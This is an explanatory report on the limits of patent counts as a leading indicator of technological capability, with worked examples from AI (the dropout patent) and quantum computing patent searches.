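# Patent data as a leading indicator of technology progress, and its limits for forecasting artificial intelligence and quantum computing

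## What patents record and what a leading indicator must do

Patent statistics are counts and other measures compiled from patent office records. Economists have used them for decades to study how much invention occurs and where. Technology forecasters want to use current filings to predict how fast a technology will improve over the next few years, which is harder. They are treating patents as a leading indicator, a measure whose changes come before changes in what they want to predict, reliably enough to improve the forecast. In this report, the thing to be predicted is capability, or what a technology can measurably do, such as an AI system's score on a benchmark or the error rate of a quantum operation.

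### The life of a patent application

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the owner must disclose how the invention works. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), protection generally lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region whose office granted it. No worldwide patent exists, although a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) can start the process in many countries. To qualify, an invention must be new, industrially useful, and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. An applicant does not have to show that the invention outperforms the best existing device, and WIPO notes that most patents cover improvements to existing inventions rather than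 breakthroughs.

Dropout, a technique for training neural networks, illustrates the stages. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, and with too few examples it tends to memorise them instead of learning a general rule. Dropout switches off a random part of the network for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. The first US patent on it, *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016), belongs to Google.

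Their record begins on 24 December 2012 with a provisional application, a preliminary filing that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does not examine but that establishes a filing date. This is the priority date, the date of the first application for an invention and the closest date in the record to the invention itself. A full application followed on 30 August 2013, and USPTO published it on 26 June 2014, eighteen months and two days after the priority date. US law sets this publication delay. According to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, the office must publish an application promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date. European practice is the same.

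US law does not require publication at 18 months for applications that have already been abandoned or are under a secrecy order. An applicant who files only in the United States can also opt out by certifying at filing that no application will follow in a country that publishes at 18 months (USPTO, *Requests for Nonpublication*). The public then usually learns of the invention only if the office grants the patent.

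The patent office then examines the application. The European Patent Office's *How to apply for a patent* describes a search for earlier inventions within about six months, after which an applicant discouraged by the results can withdraw before publication. Those who continue must request a full examination, in which three examiners raise objections and the applicant answers them or narrows the claims. The whole procedure takes two to five years. The dropout application took three years and seven months from the priority date to the grant on 2 August 2016.

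Many patent applications fail. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches 1998, first published in 1990) reports that of about 104,000 US applications in 1980, some 65,000 had become patents by the end of 1984, and only 1,400 more by the end of 1988. France granted over 90 percent of applications until the mid-1970s, while Germany granted about 35 percent in the same era. Griliches attributes this difference largely to the patent offices' procedures and resources, so a granted patent did not mark the same standard everywhere.

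A granted patent may not last its full term either. Competitors can challenge a European patent within nine months of grant, and they do so in 3 to 4 percent of cases. Owners of US patents must also pay maintenance fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant, as USPTO's *Introduction* to its maintenance rules explains, or the patent expires early. For the first dropout patent, those dates fall in February of 2020, 2024 and 2028, and the 20-year term runs to August 2033. A lapse suggests that the owner no longer thought the invention worth the fee.

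The same invention can produce several patents. Google filed a second US application on dropout in July 2016 and a third in July 2019. The third became the patent of Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2021), under the same title. There was also an international application. Counting each US application separately would give three inventions instead of one. Analysts avoid this by counting patent families, each of which groups all the applications that protect one invention in any country.

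### What the record holds, and where to find it

The front page of a patent carries most of what a forecaster uses.

| Field | In the first dropout patent | Use in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Filed December 2012, published June 2014, granted August 2016 | Place the invention in time |
| Applicant or owner | Google | Shows which firms, universities or countries are active |
| Inventors and addresses | Three in Toronto, one in Mountain View, California | Show where the work took place |
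| Classification codes | Neural-network learning methods; image recognition | Pick out the patents on one technology |
| Claims | 24 numbered statements | Define what the patent protects |
| Citations | Some two dozen papers and reports | Link the invention to earlier work |

These fields need careful interpretation. Between the first dropout patent and the third, one of the Toronto inventors' addresses changed to San Jose, so an analyst who took locations from the latest patent would place half of the inventors in California instead of a quarter. Addresses are still widely used in patent statistics. *Indicators of the internationalisation of science and technology* (2009), a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses them to map where inventions come from and who owns them across borders. Classification codes are subject labels that examiners assign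 to help them search for earlier inventions, and they follow function more than industry. Griliches repeats the example of a US subclass for dispensing liquids that held both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Each patent cites older work. Databases reverse these lists to obtain forward citations, the references that later patents make to an earlier one, which analysts read as a sign of importance.

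The usual source for statistical work is PATSTAT, the EPO's subscription database of more than 125 million applications from over 100 countries. More than 6,600 academic articles refer to it. Its main part, PATSTAT Global, also includes legal events, such as lapses, from more than 40 offices, according to the EPO's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* The EPO's free search site, Espacenet, is better suited to reading individual documents than to counting them. WIPO's PATENTSCOPE offers free access to international applications and many national collections. PatentsView covers US patents and links variant spellings of the same inventor's or company's name. Commercial services sell cleaned data and full text, and LexisNexis (2026) publishes a table of its coverage of each patent office.

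A patent database also has a cutoff date. EPO's *PATSTAT 2026 Spring edition Release notes* (2026) give the seventh week of 2026 as the time of extraction. Because of the publication delay, that edition is missing most inventions with a priority date after August 2024. A chart that ends in 2026 may therefore describe research from 2024.

People want to use patent data as an indicator because few other sources cover as much. The records are public, span most of the world and are already sorted by subject, and Griliches could chart US applications back to 1880. The OECD's manual on patent statistics (2009) calls the data "uniquely detailed" and a consistent basis for comparison across time and countries, but warns that they need careful interpretation. Research on a young technology also appears in patent records before there are sales to count. EPO and OECD's *Mapping the global quantum ecosystem*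 (2025) says that for technologies at an embryonic stage, patenting "offers an early indicator of future industrialisation and commercialisation". Griliches was warier, writing that patent statistics appear to economists short of data as "a mirage of wonderful plentitude and objectivity".

### From research spending to capability

Forecasting capability from patent counts assumes that research spending produces inventions, owners patent them, the patented inventions raise capability, and better capability leads to wider use. Patent counts measure a middle step in this chain, so the forecaster has to infer the steps before and after it.

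Looking back towards the research, the number of patents in a year is a product of three quantities:

*patents = research spending × inventions per unit of spending × share of inventions patented*

The number of patent filings depends on how many inventions are made and on the propensity to patent, which is the share of inventions that owners patent. Small percentage changes in the two add up to roughly the percentage change in filings, so the count alone cannot separate them. If filings rise by 20 percent in a year, inventors may have produced 20 percent more inventions, or the same number while owners went from patenting 30 percent of them to patenting 36 percent. For a count to track invention, the propensity to patent must hold steady or change in a way the analyst can measure. WIPO points out that many countries generally exclude mathematical methods and computer programs from patents,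 and that many companies keep their source code as a trade secret. A change in the law or in a company's policy can therefore shift the count even when the number of inventions stays the same.

If inventions become harder to find, a field can spend more on research each year and invent no faster. Unlike a budget figure, a count of inventions would show this, which is one argument for using patents. But the argument holds only if the average patent represents about as much invention as it did before. Griliches considers the uneven value of patents a harder problem than classification, because many cover minor improvements, a few prove extremely valuable, and analysts rarely know which are which.

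Forecasters most need a reliable link between patents and capability, but the patent system does less to secure that link than any other. For the link to hold, someone has to build the invention into a working system, and the invention has to improve that system. Capability also has to depend mainly on the kinds of advances that people patent. If a technology improves because its makers build larger machines, collect more data or learn to run a factory better, its performance can climb while filings stay flat. Filings can also climb while performance stays flat, as when many teams patent rival designs and users adopt only one.

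Technical progress can also lead to patents. A striking result attracts money for research, which produces patents, so filings surge after the capability has arrived. Patents can still be a useful indicator despite this, and even without a direct causal link. If one research programme produces a burst of filings and, three years later, a better machine, the filings give useful warning even if the machine uses none of the patented designs. The forecaster needs this order of events to repeat.

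Forecasting use, the last step, is separate from forecasting performance. A technology can improve for years before anyone buys it, or spread because it has become cheap while its performance stays the same. The EPO and OECD statement about industrialisation concerns use. It may well be easier to defend than a claim about performance, since a company that pays to protect an invention in several markets presumably expects to sell something there. But that expectation does not show that the same patent count predicts next year's error rate.

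### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists who follow the business cycle sort statistics by their timing. Building permits tend to fall before a recession begins, which makes them a leading indicator. Industrial production falls along with the economy, so it is a coincident indicator. The average length of unemployment keeps rising after a recovery has started, so it is a lagging indicator.

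A patent series can lead or lag the technology it tracks. Dropout became public in July 2012, when *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) reported new records on speech and object recognition. The patent's priority date came five months later, and the application became visible almost two years after the paper, so patents were a lagging indicator of this advance. One case can't establish the pattern for a whole field, and the order depends partly on the law. The United States lets inventors publish first and file within a year, while many countries treat any earlier publication as a bar to a patent. Inventors who want protection in those countries have reason to file before they publish, and the patent application may then be the first full description that outsiders see.

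A useful indicator needs a lead time that is stable as well as long enough to give warning. The lead starts on the day the forecaster can see the data, so an analyst who measures it from the priority date must subtract the 18 months before publication. If capability improves four years after a rise in filings, the forecaster has two and a half years of warning. If it improves after one year, there is no warning. Forecasters can estimate how many recent filings are still unpublished, but they are guessing about the months that matter most. If the lead has ranged from one year to nine, a rise in filings can support a forecast that capability will improve, but it gives almost no indication of when.

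The indicator must also raise few false alarms and miss few real changes. When real accelerations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the rate of false alarms per technology is low. In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies, 10 are about to improve much faster. Patents surge beforehand in 8 of those 10, but also in 18 of the other 90. The indicator is therefore right for 80 percent of the technologies in each group, but only 8 of the 26 with a surge speed up, so a forecaster who bets on every surge is wrong about 70 percent of the time. Case studies that start with successful technologies and look back for a rise in patents can't show this problem, because they leave out the 18 false alarms.

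Finally, the patents must add information beyond the technology's own past trend. Lafond, in *Forecasting Technological Progress*, brings together a decade of work on statistical models of performance curves, which chart how a technology's measured performance changes over time. The simplest forecast of this kind takes the logarithm of this year's performance and adds the average yearly gain:

*log(performance next year) = log(performance this year) + average yearly gain + error*

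If a technology has improved by 30 percent a year for a decade, extrapolating the trend predicts another 30 percent next year. Patent filings in the same field may have grown every year too, but two series that both rise will nearly always look related. Patent data helps a forecaster only if adding it to the extrapolation reduces the error. Statisticians have formal tests for whether one series helps to predict another, and the practical check is to fit the forecast with and without patents on earlier years and compare the errors on later ones. Patent data has the most to add when the trend is about to change or the technology is too young to have one, but those cases also have the fewest past examples to learn from.

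## What patent counts measure: research effort more than progress

In the early 1950s the American economist Jacob Schmookler hoped that patent totals would measure inventive output and help explain why the US economy was becoming more efficient. He found little correlation between patent totals and efficiency, so he reinterpreted the totals as a measure of inventive activity, meaning the work that goes into inventing, rather than its results. Griliches recounts this episode in his survey, and most of the research he reviews supports the narrower claim. Patent counts follow spending on research and development (R&D) closely enough to stand in for it when better figures are missing. Their connection to results is much looser, and later work on individual technologies found that the number of patents in a field does not predict how fast the technology improves.

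### How closely patents follow spending

Much of the evidence comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), where economists matched US patents to the accounts of publicly traded manufacturers. *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity* (Griliches, Pakes and Hall, 1986) describes a database of about 2,700 firms, two-thirds of which received at least one patent between 1969 and 1982. Two smaller samples tracked the same firms from year to year, one with 121 firms over 1968–75 and the other with 642 firms, using patent data for 1975–79 and R&D data from 1972.

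In these data, firms that spend more on R&D than others also patent more. R&D typically accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in patents across firms, and the link remains when economists divide both R&D and patents by the firm's assets, so company size does not explain it. A firm's patents also tend to rise when its own R&D does, but R&D accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation within a firm over time.

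A forecaster who follows patent counts over time relies on the weaker relation. In the 121-firm sample, lasting differences between firms made up 93 percent of the variation in patents (measured in logarithms), and year-to-year movement within firms made up the other 7 percent. Much of that movement is noise. In a separate study, Pakes estimated that variation unrelated to either R&D or stock returns made up about 25 percent of the differences in patenting between firms, but about 95 percent of the fluctuations within a firm. Griliches and colleagues conclude that a sudden large burst of filings by one firm probably reflects a real change in its research, while small annual changes reveal very little. Changes over five or ten years are more informative.

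To measure the strength of the relation, economists estimate a patent production function:

*log(patents) = a + b · log(R&D) + error*

The term *a* sets the firm's usual level of patenting. The term *b* is an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1 percent change in R&D. Doubling R&D multiplies expected patents by 2 to the power *b*. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on R&D and files 40 applications. If *b* is 1, doubling its budget to $100 million doubles its filings to 80. If *b* is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.23 and filings rise to only 49.

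Across firms that spend more than about $2 million on R&D, Griliches reports elasticities of patents with respect to R&D spending close to 1. Within firms over time, the estimates run from 0.3 to 0.6. He thinks the data cannot establish whether the lower figures reflect diminishing returns, with each extra dollar buying fewer inventions. Companies spend most of their R&D money on developing existing inventions, while patents tend to come early in a project. Changes in development spending therefore change total R&D spending without changing the number of patents, which lowers the estimated elasticity.

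Forecasters usually have to work in the opposite direction and infer R&D spending from patent filings. When economists use annual changes in patents to predict annual changes in R&D, the coefficient is only 0.1 to 0.2. At those values, a company whose filings double in a year has probably raised its R&D by about 7 to 15 percent.

Patents give limited early warning because they mostly rise and fall with R&D spending in the same year. In the 121-firm sample, the coefficient on R&D in the year of application was 0.56. The coefficients for spending one to four years earlier lay between −0.10 and 0.05 and were not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for spending five years earlier was small, at 0.19. The larger sample also showed a mostly same-year relation. Part of the causation may run from research success to spending, since a successful project can produce patents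 and also persuade managers to give it more money. Listed companies have normally published their R&D budget for a given year by the time that year's patent applications become public.

Patents are more useful for estimating R&D spending that nobody reports in enough detail. *The Geography of Private Sector Agricultural Innovation in the USA* (2026) compares private agricultural R&D with patents in each subsector for 1976–2010 and finds a correlation of 0.63, or 0.67 without animal health, where the patent data are incomplete. The study uses each state's share of patents to divide national R&D spending among the states because it has no direct record of spending by state. A correlation of 0.63 means one series accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the other. That may be enough to map where research happens, but it is a weak basis for interpreting year-to-year changes.

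Patent counts would be evidence of research results if they carried information beyond R&D spending. Economists have looked for that information in share prices, which should rise when investors learn that a company's research has gone well. An early study by Griliches found that patents helped explain a firm's market value after accounting for R&D. Pakes later found no significant effect from changes in patenting that were independent of R&D, and results from a larger sample were inconclusive. Manuel Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners separated spending from results more clearly. Simple patent counts tracked what companies spent on scanner research, while counts that gave more weight to heavily cited patents tracked the benefit users gained from better scanners.

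### A false signal from the Patent Office

US patent grants peaked around 1970 and fell through most of the following decade. Productivity growth slowed worldwide in the same period, and the fall in grants seemed to confirm that inventors were running out of opportunities and that the United States was losing its lead. Griliches checked this by calculating how many patents the office would have granted if it had worked at a constant pace:

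*predicted grants = 0.65 × (0.10·A₁ + 0.61·A₂ + 0.25·A₃ + 0.04·A₄)*

Here A₁ is the number of applications one year earlier, A₂ the number two years earlier, and so on. The formula assumes that the office approves 65 percent of applications and takes a fixed time to process them. The predicted series stayed almost flat through the 1970s because the number of applications had hardly fallen.

US patent grants fell in the 1970s largely because of changes at the Patent Office. In regressions covering 1925 to 1987, a 1 percent change in the number of examiners was associated with a change of about 1 percent in grants. Grants dropped most sharply in 1979 because the office had no money to print the patents it had approved. Griliches called this indicator of decline "nothing more than a bureaucratic mirage". Counting applications by filing date avoids the error. But the office's budget doesn't explain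 everything, because applications by US residents also fell by 11 percent between 1968–71 and 1977–83. Griliches suggests that the oil shocks and the weak economy of those years played a part.

### Fewer patents per research dollar

A longer decline in patent applications per research dollar is harder to explain. Between 1954 and 1987, applications by US residents showed no lasting growth, while companies' R&D spending grew by about 5 percent a year after inflation. Spending therefore rose about fivefold, and applications per research dollar fell by about four-fifths. Even if a 1 percent rise in spending raised applications by only 0.3 percent (an elasticity of 0.3), applications should have grown by some 60 percent.

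Similar figures had worried people before. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton noted that US patents had barely kept pace with population since 1885, and suspected that technical advance was slowing. In 1952 Alfred Stafford asked whether the rate of invention was declining, and Griliches cites his article as an example of how easily people make wrong predictions.

The later decline has several possible explanations. Research may have moved into industries that patent less, but Griliches calculated that this accounted for a reduction of only about 3 percent between 1957 and 1976. Research costs may also have risen 3 to 4 percent a year faster than official price indexes showed, and correcting for that would remove most of the decline. But Griliches points out that this is difficult to distinguish from inventions becoming harder to find, because either would raise the cost of each advance.

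Griliches prefers the explanation that the meaning of a patent changed. As wages rose, engineers' and lawyers' work on applications became more expensive, and owners would have stopped filing for minor inventions, so the average patent represented more invention than before. Renewal records from Europe offer some support. Patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany between 1965 and 1975, but when Schankerman and Pakes adjusted for the value of the patents, the total value per scientist held steady in Britain and Germany and dropped only slightly in France. This evidence covers one decade in three countries, and Griliches left the larger question open.

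### Most of the value lies in a few patents

The renewal records also show how unequal patents are in value. In many countries, owners must pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force, and the fee rises as the patent ages. Economists can therefore estimate how patent values are distributed from the share of patents renewed at each payment.

In the European data that Griliches reviews, owners let about half of all patents lapse within ten years, although the fees were low, and kept only about 10 percent for the full term. Patent rights were worth an average of about $7,000 per application in France and Britain, and about $17,000 per granted patent in Germany. The top 1 percent were worth more than $70,000 in France and Britain and more than $120,000 in Germany. The most valuable 5 to 10 percent of patents accounted for half of the total value.

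These figures cover the legal right to exclude competitors, which may be worth much less than the invention. In a 1957 survey, US patent owners reported their total economic gain, and the gaps were even larger. Among patents that were in use and had made money, the average gain was $577,000 and the median about $25,000. With failures and unused patents included, the average fell to $112,000 and the median to around zero.

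Such skewness means that the number of patents says little about their combined value. If patent values are independent of one another and the number of patents varies randomly around its average (as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of separate events), the count accounts for this share of the variation in total value:

*share = 1 / (1 + T²)*

T is the standard deviation of patent values divided by their mean. The renewal studies put it between 2 and 3.6, so the count accounts for between 20 percent (T = 2) and 7 percent (T = 3.6) of the variation in total value. For a company that averages 13 patents a year, chance alone would typically move the count by about 28 percent of its average. With T at 3.6, chance would typically move the total value by more than 100 percent of its average, mostly depending on whether the year included a rare valuable patent.

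For a field with 10,000 patents from many companies, the same calculation gives random swings in total value of only about 4 percent, but it assumes that the distribution of values has a finite variance. When the economist F. M. Scherer fitted a curve to the 1957 survey, the largest values dominated the distribution so much that it had no finite average. With such a distribution, a larger sample does not give a steadier average. Griliches therefore had little confidence that large samples would solve the problem. The calculation also ignores any gradual change in average value, which would bias a count of any size.

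### Which inventions firms choose to patent

The total value of patent rights in the European studies was only 10 to 15 percent of national R&D spending, so companies must recover most of their research costs in other ways. In a 1983 survey of R&D managers, a Yale team led by Richard Levin found that firms in most industries, with drugs the clear exception, did not consider patents one of the main ways they profited from innovation. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 follow-up survey answered by 1,478 US manufacturing laboratories. Managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations for which each method of protection, including patents, had protected the company's competitive advantage.

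| Method | Average share of product innovations protected | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Just over 50 percent | Ranked top in 17 industries, including chemicals and semiconductors |
| Lead time (reaching the market first) | Just over 50 percent | Ranked top in 13 industries, including computers, communications equipment and aerospace |
| Patents | Lowest of the major methods | Ranked top in none, but above 50 percent in drugs and medical equipment |

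Secrecy was clearly the leading way to protect new manufacturing processes, since outsiders rarely see them. Managers who had decided against a patent most often said that rivals could legally invent around it, and 24 percent said their main reason was the information they would have to disclose. Smaller firms were more likely to mention the cost of defending a patent in court. An unenforced patent can be worth little. *What Do Patents Mean* (Miller 2019) describes a manager who declined a licence because his competitors were already using the technology for free.

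An industry that gives patents a low rating may still file many of them. Edwin Mansfield's survey for 1981–83 found that firms in all twelve of the industries he studied patented at least half of their patentable inventions. The ratings also do not predict patents per research dollar. Drug companies rated patents highest, yet they obtained far fewer per dollar than paper companies, which rated patents slightly below average. Griliches explains that strong protection also encourages companies to spend more on research, which holds down the number of patents per dollar. A forecaster therefore cannot use an industry's survey score to estimate its inventions from its patent count.

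Firms' propensity to patent can also change in about a decade. To compare surveys from 1983 and 1994, Cohen and colleagues used only large firms and matched 33 industries. Secrecy ranked among the top two methods of protecting new products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them by 1994. Patents ranked in the top two in 7 industries in 1983 and 12 in 1994. The researchers could not explain the growth of secrecy. Many AI companies have since become more secretive too.

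Newer evidence suggests that the pattern has lasted. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used US Census surveys of nonfarm businesses from 2008 to 2015. Few firms patent, but those that do account for an overwhelming share of R&D spending. On average, firms considered utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers inventions, less important than other forms of protection. They also found that larger firms protect their intellectual property much more extensively, and that differences in the type of R&D do not easily explain this. If large companies take over a field from small ones, patent filings could rise even if invention stays the same.

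### The case against patent counts, and the reply

Jeffrey Funk argued in *Beyond Patents* (2018), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, that patents may not measure innovation or the value of science. US patent applications rose more than sixfold between 1984 and 2015, but productivity growth was no higher than before. Only 41 percent of 170 start-ups worth at least $1 billion held any patents, and only nine of the world's top 100 patent applicants were among the 100 most valuable companies.

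The comparison with company value is the weakest of these, because market value depends on many things besides innovation, and the most valuable companies included Walmart and Exxon Mobil. The start-up figures are better evidence that patents miss whole types of business. The gaps were widest among e-commerce, financial services and consumer internet companies, so they may matter less for a technology built from physical devices.

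Griliches had already answered a similar objection about productivity. He estimated that patented inventions account for at most a quarter of productivity growth and that their effects arrive after long and variable delays, so a 10 percent change in patenting could go unnoticed for years. That argument works for small changes but not for a sixfold rise. A quarter of 1.5 to 2 percent annual growth is about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. If that contribution had grown in proportion to the number of patents, it would have added some 2 points a year, which economists could hardly have missed. More likely, the average patent came to represent less invention, or each invention counted for less in a larger economy.

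Funk also objects to using patents' citations of scientific papers to measure how science feeds into technology. Patent lawyers and examiners add many of these references. Martin Meyer interviewed inventors of nanoscale technologies and found that few of their ideas had come from academic papers, and that they did not recognise many of the papers cited in their own patents. Some of the papers that patents cite are also from engineering journals rather than scientific ones. Among 143 of the billion-dollar start-ups, 18 percent had patents that cited a paper in a standard science index, but only 6 percent had patents that cited a scientific journal rather than an engineering one.

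Critics have proposed counting innovations directly. *Collaboration for the Bioeconomy* (2026) does this for Sweden with a database built from trade journals, on the grounds that patents and R&D are only proxies. Griliches distrusted such counts because they depend on someone's judgement of what qualifies as an innovation. The counts are also small. The Swedish database holds 4,972 innovations from 1970 to 2021, fewer than 100 a year, which leaves very few for any one young technology. Trade journals are also likely to report a product only when it is close to sale, long after its maker would have filed a patent.

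The defenders' main argument is therefore that patents, despite their faults, are unmatched in detail and coverage. Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, examined 1,800 articles that cited the 1990 survey to trace how researchers took up this argument over 30 years. They list familiar limits, including skewed values and uneven propensity to patent, and describe patents as a partial indicator of technological progress. They also recall the advice of the economist Chris Freeman, who helped to establish R&D statistics at the OECD, that nobody should use patents alone. However, the review measures the indicator's popularity more than its accuracy, and heavy use does not prove that an indicator works. The articles' five main themes are economic growth, the geography of innovation, company management and performance, methods for analysing patents,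 and green innovation, and do not include forecasting what a technology will be able to do.

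## Choosing which patents to count, and in what unit

Published counts of quantum technology patents differ by tens of thousands. EPO and OECD found 31,700 patent families with first publication between 2005 and 2024. Alex (2021), in *Quantum Technologies*, counted 44,394 patents from about five years of filings. SRI's *A banner year for quantum* cites an industry report that identifies nearly 70,000 active patents. All three figures could be accurate, because they come from different searches and use different units. But a forecaster who compares an older figure from one source with a newer figure from another may see growth that comes entirely from the change of method. Before using any count, a forecaster needs to know how the analyst found the patents and in what unit the analyst counted them.

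### Four ways to find the patents

The simplest method is a keyword search. Winiarczyk, Gawron and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of patent activity in the field of quantum information processing*, ran 15 queries in WIPO's PATENTSCOPE database. One searched for "qubit", the quantum version of a bit, and its variant spellings. Another searched for "quantum" together with "Grover", the inventor of a quantum search algorithm. Anyone can read and repeat such queries, but they can miss inventions described in other words and pick up patents from other fields. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Quantum Index Report 2025* (2025) uses well over a hundred terms for its national totals. They include the conference name "Quantum Week", "quantum dots", which are tiny semiconductor crystals also used in television screens, and "ion traps", which chemists also use to weigh molecules.

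Classification codes avoid the vocabulary problem because they follow an invention's function rather than its wording. The MIT report uses 20 codes for a separate chart of who files quantum computing patents. Only six belong to the group for quantum computing. Others cover quantum-well lasers, light-emitting diodes, and quantum dots that mark proteins in laboratory tests, yet the report labels 19 of the 20 as quantum computing. A code can also be introduced after the technology it describes. The code for models of quantum computing dates from January 2022, so examiners had to put earlier patents under broader headings until someone reclassified them.

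MIT's search by codes found about 2,500 patent families from companies and universities in 2023. Its keyword search, which covered all quantum technologies and counted individual filings, found about 12,000 filings in 2024.

EPO examiners who specialise in quantum technologies designed the searches for the EPO and OECD study. They divided the field into communication, computing and sensing, and then into narrower subjects such as error correction and trapped-ion computers. For these subjects they wrote queries that joined keywords to classification codes, and revised them repeatedly to catch more of the relevant patents without admitting too many unrelated ones. They ran the queries on the EPO's worldwide data, which hold more than 150 million documents, and combined the results with PATSTAT. A family could belong to more than one subject. Searches like these depend on the examiners' judgement,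 which outsiders cannot easily reproduce, but the EPO has put the resulting collections online, so anyone can check them for mistakes.

A trained text classifier learns to sort patents from examples that experts have labelled relevant or irrelevant, instead of using a written query. Alex describes a model by Choi and colleagues that learned from each patent's abstract and classification codes. It worked best with the most detailed of three code systems, so it still relied on examiners' earlier decisions. A classifier can recognise an invention that its owner describes in unusual words, but it also learns any errors in its examples. It may also miss new kinds of invention that are unlike those examples, which is a serious weakness in forecasting because they may matter most.

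### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a patent search works. Recall is the share of all relevant patents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the patents it finds that are relevant.

Suppose a database holds 1,000 families on a technology. A narrow search returns 800 families, of which 600 are relevant, so its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. A broad search returns 2,500 families, of which 900 are relevant. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision is only 36 percent. The broad total is three times the narrow one, although both searches cover the same technology. The relation is:

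*families returned = relevant families × recall ÷ precision*

Precision is easy to estimate, because an analyst can read a random sample of the results and count how many are relevant. Recall is harder, since nobody has a complete list of the relevant patents. An analyst can test it by collecting patents another way, such as from companies that work only on the technology, and checking how many of them the search finds. This test probably overestimates recall, because specialist companies tend to use the standard vocabulary.

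Alex chose a broad search and did not filter out unrelated patents by keyword, so that the results could include technologies that did not yet exist. Alex argued that the irrelevant patents were too few to distort the overall statistics, but they did affect more detailed analyses. When Alex ranked the patents by position in the citation network, the top two were for quantum dot lighting films and a treatment for constricted airways, in that order.

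A constant error harms a forecast less than a changing one. If recall and precision stay the same from year to year, the total is wrong but its growth rate is right. If precision drops from 90 to 60 percent while recall holds steady, the count rises by half even if the number of inventions has not changed.

### The Nokia case

Around 2010, counts of quantum patents were at risk of suddenly becoming less precise. Winiarczyk and colleagues noticed that Nokia was using the same stock description of a computer in patents on unrelated subjects, such as a method for tracking faces in video. The description listed the physical forms that information can take and ended by explaining that a superposition of quantum states represents a qubit.

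This sentence appeared in 257 Nokia patents and in several from other applicants. By filing year, the researchers found it in 3 documents from 2009, 54 from 2010, 102 from 2011 and 111 from 2012. Their entire sample of quantum information processing patents, which went back to 1993, contained only 523. The two leading specialist companies, D-Wave Systems and MagiQ Technologies, had 57 and 52.

A search for "qubit" in the full text of patents would therefore have made Nokia appear to be the largest owner by far, and added about one irrelevant patent for every two in the sample. It could also have hidden the sharp fall in the sample's filings after 2009, because the stock sentence was spreading at the same time. The researchers avoided the problem by searching only the front pages of patents, which carry the title and abstract. This lowered recall, because it missed patents that mention qubits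 only in the claims or detailed description.

Winiarczyk and colleagues thought the sentence might show that organisations had started to believe quantum computers were possible in 2009. It more likely came from a shared template, given the identical wording and the subjects of the patents. Adding a sentence to a template takes almost no effort, and lawyers have reason to mention every kind of hardware on which a rival might run the invention.

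### What counts as an AI patent

Artificial intelligence is even harder to define, because companies in many industries use AI methods inside other products. The table applies three possible definitions of an AI patent to five hypothetical inventions.

| Invention | Classification code for AI methods | AI term in title or abstract | AI term anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for training a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
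| Camera software that recognises faces with a neural network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Washing machine that chooses its cycle by machine learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Printer whose description mentions machine learning as an option | No | No | Yes |
| Chip for fast matrix multiplication, with no mention of AI | No | No | No |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The count ranges from one to four, and none of the definitions includes the chip, although neural networks spend most of their computing time on the kind of arithmetic it performs. The best definition depends on the forecast. Predicting how well AI systems will perform requires counting the training method and the chip. The washing machine adds little to that forecast but is needed to predict how widely manufacturers will use AI.

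The vocabulary of AI also changes quickly. A keyword list from 2010 would not include "large language model". Adding "transformer", the name of the network design behind most of these models, would also bring in patents on electrical transformers. An analyst who updates the list every year will find more of the recent AI patents, but some of the growth in the count will then come from the better list.

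### What to count as one

The choice of unit can change a total as much as the choice of search.

| Unit | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Applications | Owners who split an invention into several filings or file in many countries |
| Grants | Older inventions, and offices that decide quickly or approve readily |
| Families | Countries whose inventors file many patents at home |
| International families | Companies that sell abroad and can afford several filings |
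| Citation-weighted patents | Older patents, and countries where patents list many references |

The dropout invention, for example, counts as four applications but only one family. Applications are closer in time to the research, while grants leave out applications that examiners refused. 桐欣 (2026), in *全球量子计算企业已超400家，产业化落地提速*, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 23,000 applications and more than 12,000 grants in quantum computing over the past decade. The difference includes applications that examiners have not yet decided on, so it is not a failure rate. EPO and OECD found only 8,056 quantum computing families over twenty years. Different searches explain some of the gap between the application and family counts, and multiple applications for the same invention probably explain much of the rest.

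Two counts of patent families may still differ in the dates and locations they use. *Priority patent families granted in quantum information science and technology* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) counts a family only after a patent office has granted a patent in it. It uses the year of that first grant and takes the location from the inventors' details on the first patent. The EPO and OECD use the year of first publication and, in most figures, the applicant's location. A family first published in 2021 and first granted a patent in 2024 would therefore appear three years later in the US series.

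When a family has inventors in several countries, the analyst must also decide how to divide the credit among them. The first dropout patent named three inventors in Toronto and one in California. Whole counting gives one family to Canada and one to the United States, so the invention is counted twice. Fractional counting gives Canada 0.75 and the United States 0.25, so the total stays at one. A count by applicant would credit the whole family to the United States, because Google owns it. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2026) uses fractional counting by inventor to compare AI with other technologies.

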